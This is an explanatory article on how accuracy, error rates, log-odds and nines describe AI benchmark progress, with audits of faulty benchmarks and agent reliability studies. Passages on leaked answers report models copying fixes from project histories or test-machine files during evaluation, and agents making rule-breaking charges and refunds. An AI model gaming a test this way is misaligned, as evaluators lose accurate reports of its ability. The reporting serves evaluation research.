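# Accuracy, Error Rates and Nines of Reliability as Measures of AI Progress

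## How accuracy, error rates, odds and nines describe the same result

Accuracy is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is the usual measure of how well an AI system does on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking each answer. Suppose a new system gets 99 percent of a benchmark right where its predecessor got 90 percent. Accuracy has risen by nine percentage points, which looks modest. The error rate has fallen by nine tenths, from 10 percent to 1 percent. The odds have risen from 9 successes per failure to 99. A data centre engineer would say that reliability has gone from one nine to two. All four descriptions are correct, but a person who hears only one may badly misjudge how much the system improved.

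### Definitions and conversions

Let p be accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, 1 − p. The odds are the number of successes per failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely and negative when failure is more likely, and they have no limit in either direction. The number of nines is −log10(1 − p). Accuracies of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent give 1, 2 and 3, which is how many nines each percentage contains. Accuracies in between give fractional values, so 95 percent is about 1.3 nines.

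| Accuracy | Error rate | Odds (successes per failure) | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | −2.20 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.60 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | 6.91 | 3 |

A perfect score, such as 200 correct answers out of 200, has no finite value in log-odds or in nines.

Another way to compare two systems is relative error reduction, the fraction of the earlier system's errors that the newer one removes. Going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy is a relative error reduction of 90 percent. A relative error reduction of r adds −log10(1 − r) nines whatever the starting accuracy, so halving the errors always adds about 0.3 of a nine. Gains in nines can be added over successive improvements, unlike relative error reductions: halving the errors twice adds about 0.6 of a nine but removes 75 percent of the original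 errors, not 100 percent.

"Error reduction" can mean the share of errors removed, but people also use it for a difference in percentage points. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied a decade of systems that label photographs from the ImageNet collection. A column headed "reduction in error" gives 24.2, apparently in percentage points, for the step from AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, to a later system called BiT-L. A drop of 24 points removes 60 percent of the errors if the error rate starts at 40 percent, but only 30 percent of them if it starts at 80 percent.

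Erdil and Besiroglu did their modelling in log-odds, which avoids a problem with fitting accuracy directly. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but a straight line fitted to rising accuracy figures eventually does. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any predicted value converts back into an accuracy between 0 and 100 percent.

At high accuracy, log-odds and nines are almost the same scale in different units. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) takes the logarithm of the odds to base 10, which turns a probability of 0.9999 into about 4, its number of nines. The number of nines exceeds the base-10 log-odds by exactly −log10(p), which is 0.30 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.05 at 90 percent and 0.004 at 99 percent. Either measure therefore works when all the systems being compared are above 90 percent, but the choice matters a great deal at lower accuracies.

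### Early gains and late gains

Consider a system that climbs from 10 to 50 percent, then to 90, then to 99.

| Gain | Points | Successes multiply by | Errors divide by | Log-odds gained | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 40 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.20 | 0.26 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 5 | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 10 | 2.40 | 1.00 |

An increase in accuracy from 10 to 50 percent equals one from 50 to 90 percent in both percentage points and log-odds. But the first cuts the error rate by a factor of 1.8 and the second by a factor of 5. The increase from 90 to 99 percent is the smallest in the table by accuracy, at nine points, and the largest by error rate, log-odds and nines.

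Given the column for successes, I don't think we can conclude that accuracy is misleading and the error rate is not.

The ratio of accuracies is largest when accuracy first starts to rise, whereas the ratio of error rates is largest near the end. Measures based on the error rate make late gains look larger and early gains look smaller because they divide by the error rate, which falls as accuracy improves.

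Suppose a system used to solve 1 in 1,000 of a set of very hard problems and now solves 1 in 100. This tenfold increase is a large advance where answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, because the owner can discard the failures and keep the successes. The error rate has fallen only from 99.9 to 99 percent, a gain of 0.004 nines. The gain in log-odds is 2.31, the same as for a rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent. Log-odds therefore treat successes and failures symmetrically, but using them is also a choice, because they give a percentage point near either end of the scale far more weight than one in the middle. At 99 percent, a small change in accuracy moves the log-odds about 25 times as much as the same change at 50 percent.

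Readers of accuracy figures tend to underrate gains made when accuracy is already high, probably in part because a percentage cannot exceed 100. At 90 percent only ten points remain, so gaining nine of them looks minor. Charts add to the problem because equal distances on a page look like equal achievements. On a chart ten centimetres tall, the rise from 10 to 50 percent takes up four centimetres, the rise from 90 to 99 takes nine millimetres, and the rise from 99 to 99.9 takes less than one. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, likewise complains that each added nine seems a smaller improvement than the one before, when in use the difference is considerable. People who deal with the failures are less likely to make this mistake, since a company whose system answers 10,000 customer requests a day has 1,000 to put right at 90 percent accuracy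 and 100 at 99 percent.

### Where counting nines comes from

Industries count nines when their products are all so close to perfect that they are hard to tell apart by plain percentages. Companies that run websites or supply electricity use nines to describe availability, the share of the time that a service works. Over a year, 90 percent availability means 36.5 days without service, 99 percent means 3.65 days, 99.9 percent just under nine hours, 99.99 percent 53 minutes and 99.999 percent about five minutes.

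Makers of pure materials also count nines. A metal with 10 parts per million of impurities is 99.999 percent pure, or 5N, as Encyclopedia.pub explains, and one with 5 parts per million is labelled 5N5, although the formula gives 5.3 nines. Bell Labs purified germanium and silicon by melting and recrystallising them, and the Computer History Museum's entry *1951* reports that this left impurities as low as one part in ten billion, or ten nines.

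A count of nines means little unless readers know which impurities it covers. In September 2025 the American manufacturer Hemlock Semiconductor claimed a purity of up to twelve nines for its silicon. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* objected that such figures cover only dopants, the elements that alter how silicon conducts, and leave out carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and metals. Similarly, an AI system's score might count wrong answers but leave out answers that arrived too late to be useful.

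The number of nines depends on the unit as much as on the definition of failure. The Technium gives human drivers six nines per mile for injuries and eight for deaths, based on about one injury per million miles and one death per hundred million. Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year at that injury rate has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of causing an injury in a year, which is two nines per year.

### Steps, tasks and success thresholds

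With AI systems, the question of units comes up most often over long jobs. A task here is a whole job that gets one mark at the end, such as repairing a fault in a program. A step is one action within the task, such as opening a file or running the tests. Step accuracy is the chance of doing one step correctly, and the task success rate is the chance of completing the whole task successfully. The two can differ widely because a long task has many steps at which something can go wrong. Anyone who calls a system "99 percent reliable" therefore needs to specify what it is reliable at.

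A success threshold is the success rate someone requires before accepting that a system can do a task. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a first draft that a person will check anyway, but it is clearly too low for paying invoices. Once the threshold is fixed, evaluators can measure how long a task the system can manage at that rate, instead of how often it succeeds at tasks of one length.

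*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two questions with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours of work and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval, so her measure cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants to know the longest task the system can complete at an error rate he can tolerate, a measure with no upper limit. As models improve, she will find less and less difference between them while he continues to see gains, and both will be describing the models accurately.

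One way to measure progress in algorithms is to pick a benchmark score and see how quickly the computation needed to reach it falls. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that these estimates could vary by around a factor of ten, depending on whether the chosen score is easy or difficult to reach.

### Ranking systems and measuring the distance between them

Accuracy, error rate, log-odds and nines all rank systems in the same order on a single test, because log-odds and nines rise and the error rate falls as accuracy rises. The size of one system's lead over another, however, depends on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, and that the size of a gap on that metric usually doesn't have to mean anything in particular.

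These measures all rank systems in the same order on a single test, but their averages across several tests can produce different rankings. Suppose system A scores 50 percent on one benchmark and 99 percent on another, while system B scores 60 and 90 percent. B has the higher average accuracy, 75 percent against 74.5, but A has the higher average number of nines, 1.15 against 0.70, and the higher average log-odds. A league table that combines several benchmarks therefore depends on the choice of scale.

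Statisticians face a similar choice when they describe how much a treatment changes the probability of an outcome. They can give the difference between the two probabilities, their ratio or the ratio of the odds. *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios* (2026) compares estimates of the difference on the probability scale and estimates of both ratios on a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling and a halving are equally far from no change, whereas the raw ratios of 2 and 0.5 are 1 and 0.5 away from it.

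The choice of measure can determine whether the gap between two AI developers appears to be closing. Suppose a cheap model improves from 90 to 99 percent while an expensive one improves from 99 to 99.99. The expensive model's lead shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.99, but doubles from one nine to two. Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that, on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a developer whose computing budget grows quickly and one whose budget grows slowly eventually goes to zero, because both approach the limit. On a count of nines, the gap persists under their assumptions about how errors fall with computation. For policy, they conclude that the first kind of measure suggests advanced capability will spread widely, while a count of nines suggests it will stay with a few rich firms. Which conclusion to believe depends on whether the remaining errors matter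 to the people using the models.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with real data. It studies a benchmark that tests whether search models can find a document that states the same mathematical problem in other words. A language model wrote those documents, and the researchers suspected that a search model could raise its score by training on text produced in the same way. So they trained two versions of one model on equal numbers of examples. One version learned from examples written with the benchmark's own instructions, and the other from examples that a computer-algebra program had verified.

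On the benchmark's easy tier, the verified version ranked the right document first 17.05 percent of the time, and the version trained on benchmark-style text did so 62.38 percent of the time, a lead of 45.33 points. The researchers then tested both on real duplicates, which were competition problems that different countries had printed in different languages. There the scores were 56.52 and 66.26 percent, a lead of 9.74 points. By this measure, 78.5 percent of the benchmark lead did not carry over to real data.

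They then repeated the calculation on other scales. The share of the lead that failed to carry over to real duplicates was 80.3 percent in log-odds and 60.0 percent by relative error reduction. Working in nines from the average scores gives about 68 percent, a figure not in the paper. The lead was larger on the benchmark than on real duplicates in all eight training runs and on all three of the paper's scales, so the main finding does not depend on the scale, but the size of the effect does. A fair summary of the experiment could say that either four fifths or three fifths of the lead was an artefact.

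Habibullah and colleagues attribute the shift to a percentage point being worth less in the range of the easy-tier scores than in the range of the scores on real duplicates. This is true for error reduction, since one point removes 1.2 percent of the errors when starting from 17 percent accuracy and 2.3 percent when starting from 57 percent. In log-odds, a point is worth slightly more in the easy-tier lead (0.046) than in the lead on real duplicates (0.042), so the share rises a little on that scale instead of falling.

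All four scales are calculated from the same count of right and wrong answers, so converting a score into log-odds or nines cannot reveal an improvement that leaves the count unchanged. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of points along a line from easy to hard, with one point for each question. There may be wide stretches between neighbouring points, and a model that gets better only at problems within such a stretch will score exactly what it scored before. The paper proves that repeated testing will eventually reveal an improvement that covers more of the line than the widest empty stretch, but a narrower one can go undetected however often the test is run.

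## Measuring an error rate when few errors remain

Error rates, log-odds and nines are all calculated from a count of failures, which at high accuracy is small and easily wrong. A system with 99 percent accuracy fails five items in a test of 500. If two of those five were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, the real error rate is 0.6 percent. A different set of 500 questions might also have produced two failures or nine. Before relying on a low error rate, an evaluator should first find the faulty items, then check that the test was large enough, and then run the same tasks several times. The faulty items come first because a larger test with the same share of them would still give a wrong error rate, only with less random variation.

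### Faulty items

A faulty item is a test question whose answer key, wording or grader is wrong, usually causing good answers to be marked wrong. Suppose every answer to 5 percent of a benchmark's items is marked wrong, and a new system cuts the error rate on the sound items from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The old system fails all the faulty items and 5 percent of the other 95 percent, or 9.75 percent of the test. The new one fails about 5.5 percent. Errors on the sound items fell tenfold, a gain of one nine, but the measured error rate fell less than twofold, a gain of 0.25 nines. No system that fails the faulty items can score above 1.3 nines on this test.

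If a share f of the items is faulty and always fails, and the error rate on the rest is e, the measured error rate is f + (1 − f)e. An evaluator who knows f can solve for e, but when few errors remain, a small mistake in f changes the result a lot. With a measured error rate of 5.5 percent, taking f as 5 percent gives a true error rate of about 0.5 percent, while taking it as 4 percent gives about 1.6 percent, about three times as high. It is therefore safer to remove the faulty items than to estimate their share and correct for it.

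Recent audits have found faults in far more than 5 percent of the problems they examined. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs, with hidden tests that check whether a model's repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company picked because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests required one way of writing the repair, such as using a function name missing from the problem description. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1 percent had other faults.

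The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and the 362 that the engineers did not review may contain faults too. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, a relative error reduction of 24 percent. If every system fails all 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score is 83.6 percent, and the error rate on the other 418 problems fell from 10.4 to 3.2 percent, a relative reduction of 69 percent. Progress would then have been rapid despite the apparent slowdown in the overall score.

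However, systems don't fail every faulty problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model's training data had included some of the answers. If the leading system also passed 31 of the 82 faulty problems, its error rate on the sound ones was about 10.6 percent, more than three times the 3.2 percent above. Choosing between the two rates would require rescoring the models on the sound problems alone.

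After this audit OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. AI agents with access to the programs then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1 percent). Whether a task is broken is evidently partly a matter of opinion. A contributor to the discussion in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audited the entire set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. That figure covers tasks with ambiguous descriptions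 or overly strict tests, but not tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

The research institute Epoch AI found faults on a similar scale in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An earlier estimate had been 7 to 10 percent, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which left 295 in the main set and 43 in the hardest tier. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, says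 that all models' scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if every model had been marked wrong on most of the faulty problems, since such problems narrow the gaps between models' scores without changing their order.

When few errors remain, checking every failure takes little work, but an auditor who checks only the failures will remove the items that wrongly fail good answers and keep the ones that wrongly pass bad answers, so the corrected score will be too high. Checking a random sample of all the items avoids this bias, although it gives only a rough estimate of the share that are faulty. If 5 out of 100 sampled items are faulty, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 percent to about 11 percent.

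Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, propose a less laborious way to choose which questions to inspect. They rank six models by overall performance, collect 20 answers from each model to every question, and flag a question if stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. With models from the Qwen3 family, this method flagged 8.9 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 56 percent of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A flag is only a reason to inspect a question, because up to 5 percent of sound questions could be flagged by chance, and the share of GSM8K flagged ranged from 3.8 to 28.1 percent depending on the models used. Another option is to use benchmarks that have already been corrected, such as the "platinum benchmarks" that Vendrow and colleagues released in 2025.

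### Lucky guesses and leaked answers

Other flaws make the measured error rate too low. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses on 4 percent of the questions will get about a quarter of those right and show an error rate of about 3 percent. Guessing multiplies every error rate by three quarters, so a tenfold improvement still looks tenfold. Leaked answers are a more serious problem for measuring progress, because a newer model's training data may contain more of them than an older model's, and the difference looks like a gain in ability.

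To test for leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems.

A model with access to files or the web can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) relays a study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. By this second-hand account, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes, and its score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent once Cursor cut off the histories and restricted web access. Its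 error rate therefore more than doubled, from 12.9 to 27.0 percent. Successes that involved retrieval made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the answer.

The same benchmark can contain errors in both directions. The leading pass rate that OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3 percent, an error rate of 19.7 percent. Both of the company's counts put the share of broken tasks higher than that, so models must have passed many broken tasks, whether through weak tests, good guesses at unstated requirements or copied answers. A system's 19.7 percent may therefore consist largely of tasks it was unfairly marked as failing, and leave out tasks it should have failed.

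### How many trials a small error rate needs

Even with sound items, a short run of successes is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)^n, which drops to 5 percent when e is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of 99 percent accuracy needs about 300 trials without a failure to support it, and a claim of 99.9 percent needs about 3,000.

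| Accuracy to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 50 |
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Demonstrating each further nine takes ten times as many trials and a test with fewer faulty items. A single faulty item on which every answer is marked wrong raises the number of trials needed to show 99.9 percent accuracy from 3,000 to 4,700, even if the system gets every other item right. If one item in a thousand is faulty in this way, no number of trials will show that a system is more than 99.9 percent accurate.

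Most benchmarks are much smaller than this. Five errors in 500 items give an error rate of 1 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent, or from 2.5 nines down to 1.6. Comparing two systems is harder. If one makes ten errors in 500 and the other makes five, the difference may be due to chance. Two equally good systems that made 15 errors between them on separate sets of questions would split them at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. Giving both systems the same questions helps, because the evaluator can then ignore the questions on which they agree.

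A small benchmark of very hard problems can show that a system has remarkable abilities, but not that it is highly reliable. Even a perfect score on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 6.7 percent. For the same reason, any estimate of the longest task that a system can complete 99 percent of the time is very uncertain.

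The trials also have to cover enough different tasks. Running 30 tasks 100 times each produces 3,000 trials but gives little information about a thirty-first task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of one task. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs, so an evaluator who wants the error rate for a whole line of work also needs more tasks.

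### Running the same task again

Running each task several times shows whether the system fails on particular tasks or at random, which a single run of each task cannot show, however many tasks there are. This matters most for agents, AI systems that work through a job by taking actions such as searching the web or editing files. Repeated attempts are scored with two similarly named measures. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

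Two agents with 90 percent accuracy can fail in different ways. The first has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task, while the second always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. The first agent's pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, is 59 percent (0.9^5), and the second's is 90 percent. The order reverses for pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which is 99.999 percent for the first agent and 90 percent for the second. Someone who can check the results and keep a good one should prefer the first agent. A company that needs the same request to work every time should prefer the second, since its staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

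Overall accuracy alone doesn't determine pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes a result from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in a single attempt, and on 25 percent in all of eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2 percent of them. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks of their own, three times each with two different sets of tools, and also found that results departed systematically from p^k.

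Computing pass^k separately for each task and then averaging deals with this, but the estimation method matters when each task has few runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* runs each task five times and raises the share of successful runs to the power k, which tends to overestimate pass^k. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on a task has a pass^5 of 59 percent, but with five runs this method gives 70 percent on average, because the agent often succeeds in all five and is then scored at 100 percent. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22 percent, compared with 33 percent from raising 0.8 to the fifth power.

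When the number of runs equals k, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure and sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. It also compares the number of successes per task before and after a change to the agent. This comparison detects an improvement from one success in three runs to two, even though pass^3 stays at zero.

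Evaluators also have to decide which failures to count against the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* discards runs that ended because the account ran out of credit or the test environment crashed. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but an outage is still a failure for a customer, so a success rate that excludes such runs will overstate how often the service works.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) instead caused such failures deliberately, making calls to simulated services return errors or delays at rates from 0 to 60 percent. Pass@3, which requires at least one of three attempts to succeed, barely changed, but pass^3, which requires all three to succeed, dropped sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points, and pass^3 was 56.5 percent at the highest failure rate. An evaluator who reported only pass@3 would have concluded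 that the faults did little harm.

### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. Following industries such as aviation and nuclear power, they define reliability to include repeatability, whether an agent copes with changed conditions, whether it recognises when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They cite Vendrow and colleagues for the broader complaint that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability.

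The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA provided 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research. τ-bench provided 26 airline customer service tasks. The researchers had dropped 24 of the original 50 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with tools failing 20 percent of the time, and with changed data formats. After completing a task, each agent rated its confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

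From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, each on a scale where 1 is best.

| Group | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of changes that would turn one run's sequence into another's |
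| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
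| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that had any |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that claims 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, so it doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

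The overall reliability score is the average of a consistency score, a robustness score and the Brier score. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the robustness score is the plain average of its three metrics. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a rare catastrophe would barely lower the average.

Their main finding is that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose substantially. The improvement in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures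 well, yet many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded, even though a failing tool would seem to be the bigger obstacle.

Predictability and safety improved more. Calibration got better in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and in some cases got worse on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

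The study has already needed corrections. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, reports that the preprint, which covered 14 models, used a wrong formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a file on the test machine or from public websites, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In addition, a missing software component had made agents fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. The earlier accuracy figures therefore contained errors in both directions. After fixing these problems and adding newer models, the researchers report the same general trend, and find that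 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

### Objections to the overall reliability score

The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. On the Princeton tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0 percent and 0.85. On a 100-point scale, they differ by 63 points in accuracy and 16 in reliability, a ratio of about four to one. But the most accurate agent is 76 percent closer to a perfect accuracy score and 52 percent closer to a perfect reliability score, so by this measure reliability lags by much less. There is also no obvious reason to expect reliability to rise point for point with accuracy, because a reliability score is an average of different kinds of quantities rather than a share of attempts.

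Accuracy and reliability are also more closely related than Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. An agent that claims total confidence every time gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy. Outcome consistency depends less on accuracy, and the least accurate agent has the fifth-highest score because it fails so consistently. But high accuracy still guarantees high consistency, because there are too few failures to produce much disagreement between runs. At 99 percent accuracy, the consistency score cannot be lower than 0.96.

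This gives some weight to an objection the researchers discuss, that a sufficiently accurate agent will be reliable anyway. They accept this at 100 percent accuracy but reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. The tracker's most accurate agent reaches 80 percent, and at that accuracy outcome consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it is worth measuring separately. Commenting in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering for autonomous high-stakes work only at three to five nines of accuracy, which they don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they consider it the wrong model.

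An open review of the preprint on PREreview is favourable but questions the overall score. The reviewer notes that the right weights depend on the use, since a bank cares more about broken rules than about fluctuating costs, and that the study offers little guidance for choosing them. If some of the metrics rise and fall together, averaging them counts the same property twice. The reviewer adds that the confidence figures come from asking the model after the task, and that the language model judging the harm may itself be unreliable. Khanal and colleagues go further and call the study a theoretical treatment without empirical validation at scale, which seems unfair because the project had already carried out 500 benchmark runs for its preprint.

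The narrowness of the tests is a better reason for caution. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another scaffold might produce a different ranking. If the 26 airline tasks are treated as a sample of airline work, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and running each task five times does little to reduce it. The randomness setting is a further complication because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their makers' defaults, while the others ran at zero.

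Separate scores can also reveal patterns that an average hides. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research, after accuracy had become too high to tell them apart. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but the agents were poorly calibrated. Across all runs, their average success rate was 93 percent while their average stated confidence was only 32.1 percent, so a user who trusted those statements would have rechecked a lot of correct work.

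*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton metrics but rejects the overall score, keeping each result separate. Under its method, evaluators set a minimum for every metric before the runs begin. For example, the top-ranked agent on the Princeton tracker would clear a minimum of 0.8 with its overall score of 0.87, but not with its discrimination score of 0.75.

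## Calculating success on a long task from reliability per step

The simplest way to estimate a system's chance of completing a long task is to multiply its probabilities of success on each step. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. By this compounding rule, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time.

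### From step accuracy to horizon length

The rule also gives the horizon length H, the number of steps a system can complete at a required task success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so H is close to −ln(s)/(1 − p). For a success rate of 50 percent, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 50-step task |
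|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 | 95% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 | 99.5% |

The horizons are rounded. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of success is slightly above half for a 68-step task and slightly below half for a 69-step task.

Each further nine divides the error rate per step by ten and so multiplies the horizon by about ten, with no upper limit. The last column shows the success rate on a task of 50 steps, which cannot exceed 100 percent and rises unevenly. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability per step raises it more than a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 61 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises it to 95 percent, and the next nine adds only about four points. Somebody who follows only this task will see a breakthrough and then a slowdown, although the error rate per step fell tenfold each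 time.

Expressing the success rate of the whole task in nines removes most of the apparent slowdown. When failures are rare, a task of n steps, each with success rate p, fails about n(1 − p) of the time, so it has about log10(n) fewer nines than a single step. For 50 steps the difference is 1.7, so three nines per step give 1.3 nines for the task, and four give 2.3.

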